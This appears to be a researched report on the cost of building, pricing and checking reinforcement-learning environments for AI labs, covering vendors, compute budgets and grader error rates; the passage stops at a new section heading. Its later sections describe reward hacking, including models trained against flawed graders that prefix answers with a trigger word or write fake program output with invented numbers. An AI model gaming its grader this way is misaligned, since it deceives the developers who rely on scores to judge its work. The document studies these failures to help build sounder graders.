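# What reinforcement learning environments cost to build, check and maintain

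## What is an RL environment, and what do labs pay for one?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. An RL environment is the software setting in which the model makes these attempts, such as a code repository, a copy of a shopping website, or a simulated office with email and spreadsheets. AI labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that develop the most capable models) buy environments in large numbers, and a small industry has grown up to supply them.

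Language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text, mostly from the web. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards and needs tasks with a way to score each attempt. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, observe that most of these tasks have to be built from scratch, whereas pretraining could draw on the whole internet. Barber and Denain, writing in early 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, trace the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1 model, which trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Labs have since added office tasks, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records.

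### How a model learns from scored attempts

The environment determines what the model can do (run code, click a button, search a folder) and what happens after each action. A task is one assignment inside the environment, with a prompt that describes the goal and a grader that scores the result. The grader may be a set of software tests, a comparison with a reference answer, or a second model that scores the work against a rubric.

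One example of an RL environment starts with a code repository frozen just before a programmer fixed a bug. The environment supplies the files, an operating system and the tools to edit and run the code. The prompt describes the bug. The model reads the code, changes it, perhaps runs it a few times, and stops. The grader then runs the tests to check that those that failed because of the bug now pass and those that passed before still pass.

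One complete attempt at a task is called a rollout. The training system runs many rollouts of the same task and compares their scores. The number of rollouts it compares in one training step is the group size. Suppose the group size is eight, and two rollouts pass with a score of 1 while six fail with a score of 0. The average score is 0.25. In GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, each rollout's credit is its score minus that average, so the passing rollouts get +0.75 and the failing ones get −0.25 (the standard version also divides by the spread of the scores). The system then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the passing rollouts more likely and those in the failing rollouts less likely.

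If all eight rollouts pass or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. A lab therefore needs tasks that its current model solves some of the time. It also needs a grader that gives high scores only to real solutions, because training reinforces whatever the grader rewards, including tricks that pass the tests without solving the task (reward hacking).

A copied business application works the same way, but its costs are structured differently. In Barber and Denain's example, a copy of Excel, the prompt asks for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's table with a reference solution. Engineers first have to build the spreadsheet program, which is expensive. After that, a task designer can load another dataset or ask for another kind of table, and each new task needs only a prompt and a grader. One such environment might support hundreds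 of tasks.

Rewording a prompt can be enough to create a different task. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes Calendar Gym, a scheduling environment from the data company Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the prompt named calendars by their exact identifiers, and about 40% when it described the same calendars in ordinary language.

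Coding tasks have less setup to share. A bug belongs to one state of one repository, with its own tests and its own versions of supporting software. Setting up that state is relatively cheap because the code already exists, so coding environments commonly hold a single task. The number of tasks matters when reading prices, because people in the trade use "environment" to mean either one software container with one task in it or a whole collection of such containers.

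### How Mechanize makes a task

Mechanize, a San Francisco company founded in 2025, builds coding environments and sells them to the leading labs. It does not train models itself, according to its job advertisement *Junior Software Engineer*. Mechanize has also published an unusually detailed account of how it creates tasks, written for prospective applicants. One engineer is responsible for each task from start to finish and spends most of the time directing coding agents instead of writing code by hand.

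The engineer first looks for something that current models do badly. New hires tend to underestimate the models, and the company advises taking the first idea and making it ten times harder. It prefers tasks with several sources of difficulty, such as a subtle display fault that the model can track down only by questioning a simulated colleague.

The next part is the grader, which usually combines tests with a rubric for a judging model. Tests are reliable, but they require a detailed prompt, because a test can fairly check only for things the model could have known about. A judging model can handle more varied solutions but may grade the same work differently each time.

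The first version of a grader is rarely good enough, and quality assurance takes more time than any other phase. The engineer runs strong models on the task, reads what they did, fixes the grader and runs the models again. Each round can be slow because the models work for a long time.

The engineer must also read many sampled transcripts and explain whether the models fail because they are weak or because the task is faulty. Mechanize counts it as a useful failure when a model hard-codes English text in an application that supports several languages, because a careful programmer would not do that. In another case, the task was at fault. The prompt asked the model to push its work to the main branch. The model made its own copy of the repository and pushed to the main branch there, but scored zero because the grader checked only the original. Training on that task would penalise a reasonable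 reading of the prompt.

All this takes roughly a week from idea to submission, after which colleagues review the task. Mechanize's listing for new graduates, *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer*, offers a base salary of $300,000. Its recruitment page advertises $300,000 to $400,000 for software engineers, or about $5,800 to $7,700 a week.

This estimate is rough and probably low. It leaves out equity, insurance, reviewers' time, the office and the computing bill for the trial runs. It also leaves out bonuses, which can exceed base salary for top performers, although those people presumably finish more tasks too. These omissions are slightly offset because an engineer may start a second task while waiting for runs on the first, so a calendar week is not always a full week of labour. The estimate is also based on only one company, which pays San Francisco salaries.

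### What labs pay

Prices are mostly private. The best public evidence comes from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at environment startups, frontier labs and "neolabs" (newer AI developers such as Cursor), half on calls and half by text or email. Kourabi and Patel add a price for copied websites but don't say how many buyers or sellers it is based on.

| What the lab buys | Reported price | Basis |
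|---|---|---|
| One task, usual range | $200–$2,000 | Several interviewees of Barber and Denain, among them a seller and a neolab researcher |
| One especially complex software task | $20,000, rarely | Barber and Denain, quoting a seller |
| A copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A faithful copy of a product like Slack | about $300,000 | One interviewee of Barber and Denain |
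| Exclusive instead of shared use | 4–5 times the price | Two sellers interviewed by Barber and Denain |
| A whole contract | often six to seven figures a quarter | A seller and a neolab researcher interviewed by Barber and Denain |

The sample of eighteen people is small and non-random, and several of the figures come from only one or two of them. Sellers also have a reason to quote high prices. The usual price range for a task is the best-supported figure, because a researcher at a neolab, who had no environments to sell, recognised it too. The figure for a copy of Slack has some loose support from the blogger andersonbcdefg, who is sceptical of the business. He or she writes in *Don't build an RL environment startup* that labs regularly pay hundreds of thousands of dollars, and sometimes millions, for copies of Salesforce and of the project-management tool Linear.

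A $300,000 copy of Slack differs from a $20,000 website copy mostly in fidelity. The website copy need only reproduce the pages and buttons that an agent will use, and vendors often hire overseas developers to build it. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these, according to Kourabi and Patel; 300 of them would cost $6 million. The lab pays once and can reuse the copy for later models. Spread over 200 tasks, the website adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500, not counting the prompts and graders. Cheap copies can be buggy, though. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that vendors let an AI write it and barely check the result.

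The usual price of a task is harder to reconcile with the week Mechanize spends on one. According to andersonbcdefg, the skilled people who do this kind of work earn $50 to $200 an hour. At $100 an hour, the usual price pays for 2 to 20 hours of work, with nothing left for overheads or profit. Mechanize spends about 40 hours on a task, at roughly $144 an hour.

Prices surely vary partly because these are different goods. An accountant can write a new task for a finished spreadsheet program in a few hours. Mechanize makes long software engineering tasks, and Barber and Denain's interviewees had occasionally seen prices of $20,000 for tasks of that kind. Labs also extract simpler coding tasks automatically from public repositories, so they have little reason to pay a week's wages for an ordinary bug fix.

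Repeat sales may explain some of the rest. A task that costs $5,800 to make loses money at $2,000 if one lab buys it and makes a little if three do. If the usual range refers to shared use, an exclusive buyer would pay $8,000 to $10,000 for a task at the top of the range, which covers the engineer's week. Barber and Denain do not specify whether the range describes shared or exclusive sales. Kourabi and Patel report that most of the startups sell under exclusive contracts. If the range reflects those contracts, $2,000 may already include the premium for exclusivity, and repeat sales would explain very little.

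Mechanize thinks labs should pay more. Its *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, written when xAI's Grok 4 was a current model, argues that spending much less than $500 on a task is inefficient, because a poor task wastes the computing time spent training on it. The company expected the figure to reach a few thousand dollars within a year. Mechanize is a seller and has an interest in higher prices, and the bottom of the range reported in early 2026 was still $200.

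### Who sells, and who builds in-house

Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 environment startups in January 2026. Almost all were at the seed stage, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. They compete with older data suppliers such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, whose main product used to be human-labelled data. These firms offer staff. A lab that suddenly wants many tasks written by accountants would need months to hire the accountants, whereas a supplier already has them, according to a founder quoted by Barber and Denain.

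In July 2026 Mercor also bought a software supplier, Deeptune, a New York startup that had copied hundreds of business applications in two years and had Mercor as a customer. According to Riley (2026), in *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, Deeptune supplies the applications, and Mercor's network of experts writes the tasks and graders that go inside them. The companies did not disclose the price.

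Labs also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that they were doing "substantially more" of it. Building in-house saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret. For AI research tasks, their own staff are also the experts. OpenAI has been assembling an in-house team for human data, and xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. Google owns Docs, Sheets and Drive, so it does not need to copy them, although Kourabi and Patel think internal politics has slowed its use of what it knows about how people work in them.

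Anthropic, by contrast, buys from more than a dozen vendors, often as a new company's first customer. Kourabi and Patel, who are inferring the company's motives from outside, think it wants environments to become a commodity. Competition among many suppliers lowers prices, and a lively market attracts investors whose money subsidises the environments further. Managing so many suppliers takes work, and Anthropic has built a platform for it. Kourabi and Patel believe it also makes most vendors build to set technical frameworks. Common frameworks would also make vendors easier to replace, which would help Anthropic negotiate. By the same account, OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall.

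Investors are funding startups that build RL environments. Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole companies down to their support tickets and Slack threads, has raised $40 million, Dina (2026) reported in July in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Plato raised $16 million in October, some of which will go to professionals who rebuild their own jobs as simulations, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. A startup with fresh capital can sell below cost for a while, which is another reason the price of a task may be lower than the cost of making it.

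Halluminate, a San Francisco company with nine employees, builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, that the company is profitable, that four of the top five American closed-model labs are paying customers, and that its annualised revenue has passed the "mid-eight figures". If that means about $50 million, revenue per employee is above $5 million.

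Halluminate's revenue and headcount don't reveal its profit margin, because the nine employees are only part of its workforce. The company relies on a network of outside experts, and practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed the 88 tasks in a benchmark it released in August. If the nine employees cost $500,000 each, or $4.5 million in all, about $45 million would remain. That could be profit, or it could pay for 450,000 hours of expert work at $100 an hour, the equivalent of more than 200 people working full time. Wu's figure also projects a year's revenue from a single quarter, and a business with four or five large customers can have one unusually good quarter. If his account is accurate, labs are willing to pay tens of millions of dollars a year for specialised financial environments, and at least one vendor covers its costs, though its margin is not public.

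andersonbcdefg doubts that comfortable margins can last anywhere in the business. Vendors have already copied the obvious websites. Unemployed computer science graduates with coding agents can build more, and Prime Intellect, an AI company, runs a hub of free ones. Once models have mastered a skill, an environment that teaches it is worth almost nothing. The argument is strongest for plain website copies, where a competitor needs little beyond a coding agent and some patience. It is weaker for work like Mechanize's, in which most of the labour goes into checking, or Halluminate's, which depends on people who have actually closed deals. Neither Shao nor Riley gives a price for a single task or application, so their reports cannot settle whether unit prices have fallen since the start of 2026.

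They do come from a period when buyers began paying large sums for the companies themselves. In August 2026 Google was in talks with Mechanize over a deal worth more than $1.5 billion, according to four unnamed Business Insider sources cited in Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) describes a non-exclusive licence to the technology and the hiring of some of the staff. IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google had completed the deal by 12 September and that a Mechanize co-founder had been at Google DeepMind since August.

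Other labs may now hesitate to buy from Mechanize, even though the licence is non-exclusive. When Meta absorbed most of Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, several labs largely stopped using Scale so that Meta would not learn what data they wanted. Task sales explain little of the price. If each of Mechanize's 35 people finished a task every week, and each task sold once for $20,000, which is rare, the company would take in about $36 million a year. Google would be paying about 40 times that, presumably for the engineers and their knowledge of where coding models fail.

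## How much is a task worth next to the compute spent on it?

Besides paying for a task, a lab has to pay to run it on expensive chips, often hundreds of times. Mechanize bases its case for higher task prices on the size of that compute cost.

### The $2,400 calculation

In August 2025, Mechanize treated the price of Grok 4, then $15 per million output tokens, as the true cost of training, because xAI could have sold the same computing time to customers at that price.

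The next input is the length of a rollout. A typical attempt at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes, took about 20,000 tokens. Mechanize was already seeing about 100,000 on newer training tasks, and Epoch AI had observed lengths growing fivefold a year. One more year of that growth gives 500,000. With a group size of 64, which Mechanize takes from the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the cost of one training run is:

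500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 rollouts = $480 per task

Labs use a task in several runs, some for research and some for the final model. Mechanize assumes five runs, which brings the compute spent on each task to $2,400.

The $2,400 total was a forecast for about August 2026. With the 100,000 tokens used in 2025, a run costs $96 and five runs cost $480, so the company set a rough minimum of $500. Barber and Denain, writing in early 2026, quote the $2,400 as if labs were already spending it.

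Mechanize thinks the price of a task should roughly keep pace with the compute spent on it, so it predicted that tasks would cost a few thousand dollars each within a year. About halfway through that year, the usual price was $200 to $2,000, and the top of that range only just reached the bottom of the predicted one. On that early evidence, the prediction was too high for an ordinary task, but it may have been right for long software tasks like Mechanize's own, which cost $5,800 or more in labour.

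### Greenblatt's lower estimate

In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separately estimated that a hard software task would use $10 to $1,000 of compute. He guessed that a long rollout costs $0.10 to $1 and that a lab might do 100 to 1,000 of them per task. Mechanize's count of 320 rollouts (64 in each of five runs) is within his range, but its estimate of $7.50 per rollout is well above his upper figure of $1.

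A reader pointed this out in the comments, and Greenblatt gave two reasons for his lower figure. Labs train on many smaller tasks that need fewer tokens, and API prices (what developers pay to use a model through its programming interface) may be three times what the compute costs the company. He accepted that the gap narrows a good deal for the hardest software tasks.

He also expected labs to spend only about a tenth as much on environments as on RL compute. Labs have an industrial process for buying more chips but nothing comparable for buying good environments, so they can't quickly increase spending on environments without wasting money. Overall, he thought Mechanize's forecast was at least ten times too high for the average environment, but more believable for some high-quality ones.

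Each row below changes Mechanize's assumptions only as described.

| Assumption | Compute per task |
|---|---|
| Mechanize's forecast | $2,400 |
| 100,000 tokens per rollout | $480 |
| 2 million tokens per rollout | $9,600 |
| Real cost one third of the API price | $800 |
| Group size of 16 | $600 |
| One run instead of five | $480 |
| 100,000 tokens, at one third of the API price | $160 |

The table includes a row for 2 million tokens because the same reader noted that hard software tasks often use millions of tokens. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog also thought Greenblatt's range was too low by one or two orders of magnitude.

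Greenblatt's one-tenth ratio changes what a lab should pay for the task but leaves the compute bill the same. Applied to $2,400, it gives a price of $240, and applied to the last row, it gives $16, or about ten minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Labs evidently pay more than that for the tasks they buy, but they also train on tasks that they extract automatically from public code, which lowers their average cost per task.

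### Token prices and rollout lengths in 2026

Company accounts allow a rough check on the markup. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025 and spent $2.7 billion on inference, the computing that serves customers, so its prices were about 1.7 times its inference costs. The Decoder, a technology news site, gives OpenAI's adjusted gross margin as 33%, which implies a factor of 1.5. These are averages over whole businesses, and the markup on API sales alone could be higher.

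Anthropic's markup has probably risen since. It had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If that expense covers both research and inference, and inference is 60% of it, the markup is almost exactly Greenblatt's factor of three.

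Whether to subtract the markup depends on what the lab would otherwise do with the chips. If customers are waiting for capacity, the lab gives up an hour of sales for each hour of training, and Mechanize is right to use the full price. If the lab would have kept the chips for research anyway, the lab's own cost is the better measure.

Token prices have also fallen. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's effective price had dropped 38% since the start of August, to 48 cents, and Anthropic's had dropped 22%, to 90 cents. These are presumably prices per million tokens, averaged over everything customers send and receive. At 90 cents instead of $15, the $2,400 would fall to $144.

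That is too low, because such an average includes a lot of cheap text that the model only reads. Consider an agent that takes 100 steps and adds 5,000 tokens to its transcript at each one. The finished transcript has 500,000 tokens, but if the agent rereads the transcript so far at every step, it processes about 25 million. At 90 cents per million, the rollout costs about $23, three times Mechanize's figure. A training system can store most of its earlier work instead of repeating it, so $23 is surely too high. At 2026 prices, a rollout could cost anywhere from well under a dollar to well over Mechanize's $7.50.

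Epoch AI also finds that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Labs gain less from this than their customers do, because labs are usually training a more capable model than last year's.

There is less evidence on rollout lengths. Extending Mechanize's fivefold trend to December 2026 gives about 800,000 tokens per rollout. At $5 per million tokens, a third of the old Grok price, a rollout would cost $4 and 320 of them about $1,300. That figure is an extrapolation, but it suggests that Mechanize's estimate is still the right order of magnitude for a hard software task.

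### Does more expensive compute call for more expensive tasks?

Mechanize then argues that data and compute are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. It compares buying cheap tasks to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. This is a fair warning against skimping on tasks, but it doesn't imply that they should cost nearly as much as the compute, since even the right tyres cost far less than the car.

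A simple production function makes the same point. Let D be a lab's spending on tasks and C its spending on compute, and suppose that the model's improvement is

D^a × C^(1−a), with a between 0 and 1.

Economists call this form Cobb-Douglas. The two inputs are complements, since the lab achieves nothing if it lacks either one. With a fixed total budget, the lab does best by spending the share a on tasks. If a is 1/2, it should spend equally on both. If a is 1/11, it should spend one dollar on tasks for every ten on compute, which is Greenblatt's ratio.

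The value of *a* also determines how much a lab loses by using a cheap task. In Mechanize's example, a lab pays $100 for a task and then spends $2,400 running it. If *a* is 1/2, the lab gets only 39% of the improvement that an even split of the same $2,500 would have bought. If *a* is 1/11, it gets 97.5% of the best possible result.

Stronger complementarity would not make the ratio one to one either. Even if tasks and compute worked only in fixed proportions, the right proportion could be one to ten. In that case, cheaper chips would raise tasks' share of the budget, because the lab would need as many tasks as before but pay less to run them.

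A lab can spend D on many cheap tasks or a few expensive ones. Greenblatt considers a budget of $1 billion, which would buy 10 million environments at $100 each, 1 million at $1,000 or 100,000 at $10,000. He doesn't know which is best.

There is a sound reason for the price to rise with compute, however: a bad task uses up chips just as a good one does. Suppose that a task bought for p dollars teaches the model an amount p^b, with b between 0 and 1, and costs c dollars of compute. A lab with budget B can afford B/(p + c) such tasks. It learns the most in total when

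p = c × b/(1 − b).

The best price is then proportional to the compute spent on each task, as Mechanize argues. If rollouts become five times as expensive, the lab should pay five times as much for the task. But the price equals the compute spending only when b is 1/2. When b is 1/11, a task that uses $2,400 of compute is worth $240. Labs reportedly pay $200 to $2,000 per task, which for that task would fit values of b from about 0.08 to 0.45. Nobody has published a measurement of b.

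A lab can also use more compute without using more on each task. If its compute budget doubles and it trains on twice as many tasks of the same length, its total spending on tasks doubles, but the best price per task doesn't change. Mechanize's prediction therefore depends on rollouts getting longer, as they have been, and not simply on labs buying more chips.

The model above assumes that the thousandth task is as useful for training as the first, which works against Mechanize's case. Mechanize complains that tasks generated in bulk by software resemble each other and give weak reward signals. If so, each additional one adds less, and the money is better spent on quality.

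### What labs budget for tasks and for compute

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's spending on research compute, which they put at a projected $19 billion for 2026, about double the 2025 figure. They conclude that spending on compute will "dwarf" spending on environments, even allowing for Anthropic's smaller size.

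The $1 billion is about 5% of the $19 billion, but the two figures belong to different companies. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's own research compute in 2025 at $4.1 billion, so the $1 billion would be almost a quarter of it. But much of the spending would have fallen in 2026, when Anthropic's compute costs were growing very fast. The $8.9 billion it spent on compute in six months comes to about $18 billion a year. If half of that is research, the share falls to 11%. Anthropic's actual spending on environments is not public.

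OpenAI's share for 2025 looks similar, at about 11%. ForkLog's *Office AI*, which summarises The Information's reporting, says OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030. The company expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*.

(There is a second $19 billion in circulation. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) gives it as OpenAI's entire research and development spending in 2025, of which compute is only a part.)

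Spending on experts and environments may be shrinking relative to research compute. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between research and inference. The same split in 2026 would put about $25 billion toward research. If the budget for experts and environments grows steadily from $1 billion to $8 billion, it will reach about $1.5 billion in 2026, or 6% of the research compute.

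These are shares of research compute, which includes pretraining and experiments as well as RL, so they are not directly comparable with Greenblatt's tenth, which refers to RL compute alone. If RL is half of research compute, 6% of research compute equals 12% of RL compute.

Another report, PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report*, gives a forecast in which OpenAI's data budget tapers from $500 million "this year" to $200 million a year towards the end of the decade. The article reads as if the forecast were new, but its other figures, including the $14 billion loss, match those in Weinberg's October 2024 article, *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026*. The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, an account of the 2024 documents, dates a matching cash-burn figure of $340 million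 to the first half of 2024. "This year" is therefore probably 2024.

The two forecasts may also count different things. The older one covers the cost of acquiring training data, which could include licences for existing text. The later one covers experts and RL environments. The most likely explanation is that in 2024, when its reasoning models were new, OpenAI expected to buy less data, but it later found that RL required a lot of paid work.

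### Does human data cost more than compute?

Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Barber and Denain. It compares the total 2024 revenues of data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge and Mercor, with the compute costs of that year's leading models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B. The revenues were about 3.1 times the compute costs.

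According to their footnotes, they count only the compute for each model's final training run and leave out the research that came before it, which explains much of the difference. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax.

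If OpenAI's split between final runs and other research compute was typical, labelling revenue of 3.1 times the cost of the final runs is only about 30% of research compute. With MiniMax's split, it is 70%. Labelling revenue is therefore larger than the cost of the final runs but smaller than the cost of all research compute. Even 30% is well above the 5% to 11% in most of the budget comparisons. Part of the remaining gap may arise because Zhu and Kang count labelling companies' sales to all customers and for all kinds of data, while their compute total covers a handful of models. Research compute has also grown a great deal since 2024.

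One of Zhu and Kang's case studies is MiniMax, which spent about $500,000 on compute for the RL training of its M1 model, using some 140,000 samples. They assume that a human-made sample would cost $100, which gives $14 million for data, or 28 times the compute. MiniMax did not disclose what it paid for data. But even if the assumption is right, $14 million is about 10% of the $141 million that Denain and Wu report MiniMax spent on research compute over four quarters.

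The larger compute figure is the relevant one for a frontier lab, because the lab has to pay for the experiments that show which training methods work. A company that follows can learn some of this from others and avoid part of the cost. Human-made tasks could then take up a larger share of its budget, unless it copies those too, for instance by training on a stronger model's output.

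## What does it take to keep graders sound and tasks useful?

At Mechanize, most of the work of checking a task goes into its grader. A grader can accept wrong work, reject right work, score the same work differently from one run to the next, or test for requirements that aren't in the prompt. Even a task with a perfect grader stops being useful once the model solves it easily, so labs have to keep buying replacements.

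### How graders go wrong

In an example from Mechanize, the grader required a particular parameter name in an API route (an address where other programs can request data), but the name was not in the prompt and the model could not have inferred it. A solution that used any other sensible name would fail. Adding the name to the prompt solves the problem, but a prompt that specifies everything the tests rely on leaves the model fewer decisions to make, and those decisions may be what the task was meant to teach.

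Tests can also give different results on the same code, for instance because they depend on timing. *BeyondSWE* (2026) describes a coding benchmark whose builders run each task's tests five times and discard the task if the results vary. This removes the least stable tests, but a test that fails at random one time in ten will still pass five times in a row 59% of the time.

Judging models are more flexible than fixed tests but easier to fool. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a judging model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The rule-based checkers' errors are mostly about format, such as rejecting "0.5" when the answer key has "1/2".

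Fixed tests for code often accept wrong programs, because they try only a few inputs and a wrong program can handle those correctly. Using several judging models instead of one helps less than it might seem. In one reviewed study, nine leading judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

### How many tests are faulty?

The best evidence comes from public coding benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they covered features that the prompt did not describe. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the prompt never mentions, so a correct solution without that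 function crashes before the tests can check it. Another task describes one bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

OpenAI chose these 138 tasks because its o3 model often failed them, so their 59.4% fault rate overstates the rate for the whole benchmark. About 82 of them are faulty, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks have faults, even though three experts had vetted every task in 2024.

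Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for incorrect solutions that the same benchmark accepts. They used language models to help write stronger tests, then ran them on 11,041 code changes that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these changes, or 19.8%. In one task, the original tests tried only text passwords, so they passed 25 faulty solutions that could not handle a password given as a number. Some of the new tests may be too strict, although the method includes a step to loosen them.

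METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the original projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the benchmark's automated grader. Some of those rejections are presumably over style and design, so only part of that half is grader error.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but it withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. The best models' pass rate on the public tasks had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If only 70% of the tasks are sound, these models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Either the tests checked too little, or the models guessed an unstated requirement or already knew the answer.

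Tasks that labs buy may be better than this. Mechanize says rigorous checking distinguishes its tasks from benchmarks scraped from public code, though it gives no error rates. But labs also extract training tasks from public repositories by much the same method used to build these benchmarks, and those tasks probably have similar faults.

Datacurve, which makes a rival to SWE-Bench Pro called DeepSWE, measured how often each benchmark's graders accept wrong solutions and reject right ones. It took 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a judging model decide which solutions were right. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that SWE-Bench Pro's graders accepted 8.5% of wrong solutions and rejected 24% of right ones, while DeepSWE's accepted 0.3% and rejected 1.1%. Datacurve has an interest in the comparison,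 and the judging model could have made mistakes, but the gap is large.

### Why hard tasks need better graders

Suppose 3% of attempts at a task succeed, and the grader accepts every success but also 2% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it rewards 30 successes and about 19 failures, so 39% of the rewarded attempts are failures. If half of all attempts succeed, the same grader rewards 500 successes and 10 failures, so only 2% of the rewarded attempts are failures.

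In general, let p be the true pass rate, f the share of wrong work that the grader accepts and r the share of right work that it rejects. The wrong share of rewarded attempts is

(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + p(1 − r)].

| Grader | f | r | Wrong share at p = 3% | Wrong share at p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 2% | 0% | 39% | 2% |
| Datacurve's figures for SWE-Bench Pro | 8.5% | 24% | 78% | 10% |
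| Datacurve's figures for DeepSWE | 0.3% | 1.1% | 9% | 0.3% |

The table assumes that a grader makes mistakes at the same rate on hard and easy tasks, which may be generous to it.

The training algorithm also gives rare successes more weight, because standard GRPO divides each rollout's credit by the standard deviation of its group's scores. If only one of 64 rollouts gets a reward, it receives a credit of about 7.9, whereas each passing rollout in an evenly split group receives 1. A single false reward on a hard task can therefore change the model substantially.

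### What wrong rewards do to training

A model can still learn from a grader like SWE-Bench Pro's because right work scores higher on average than wrong work, even though most of the rewards for a hard task would go to wrong work. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training still improves the model despite random grading errors, as long as the grader accepts right work more often than wrong work. The gap between those two rates determines how fast the model learns. Datacurve's figures put the gap at 67.5 percentage points, which suggests learning at about two thirds of the speed possible with an error-free grader.

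Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similarly little harm. They trained a small model on 374 short Python problems and reversed every test result in a randomly chosen share of rollout groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one percentage point of the score with clean rewards, and with 30% it was about two points lower. They measured this on only 90 problems, and their data are consistent with a loss of almost three points at the 20% level. All three work at Handshake, which sells training data to labs.

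Their errors were also unusually mild because the system drew new ones each time it used a problem, whereas a bad test in a real grader stays the same. In single runs, Plesner and colleagues found that the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.704 when they replaced the tests with a weak judging model, but was 0.871 with a stronger judge.

Lasting errors did more damage in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). Zhu and Kang took 600 tasks from a widely used set of database questions, found mistakes in 62%, and corrected them. Models trained on the uncorrected tasks were 5–12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. In maths, accuracy was 1.5% lower when a tenth of the answer key was wrong and 9.8% lower when all of it was.

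The worst grader errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately flawed graders. Random errors mostly slowed learning, and so did a grader that rejected right answers in a certain format, because the model stopped using that format. They then had the grader accept any answer containing a chosen word.

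When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly sound reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under a correct grader. When the word was "python", the model began writing fake program output with invented numbers, and its accuracy fell below 1%. A grader like this can look fine before training because an untrained model may rarely use the word.

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their review that the kind of error matters more than the rate. This reconciles most of the results, including one in which loose tests raised the training score by about 8 points, but the model never learned to exploit them and its accuracy on new problems barely changed.

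Almost all of this evidence comes from small models. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and none tested how grader errors affect the training of agents on long tasks. A stronger model with hours to work has more chances to find a weakness in the grader, so these experiments probably understate the risk for a leading lab. Barber and Denain's interviewees seem to share this concern. They named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations".

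Some repairs are cheap. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated process that fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60. But in the same work, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote were defective, so the repairs still need review by a person or a further check.

### Why tasks wear out

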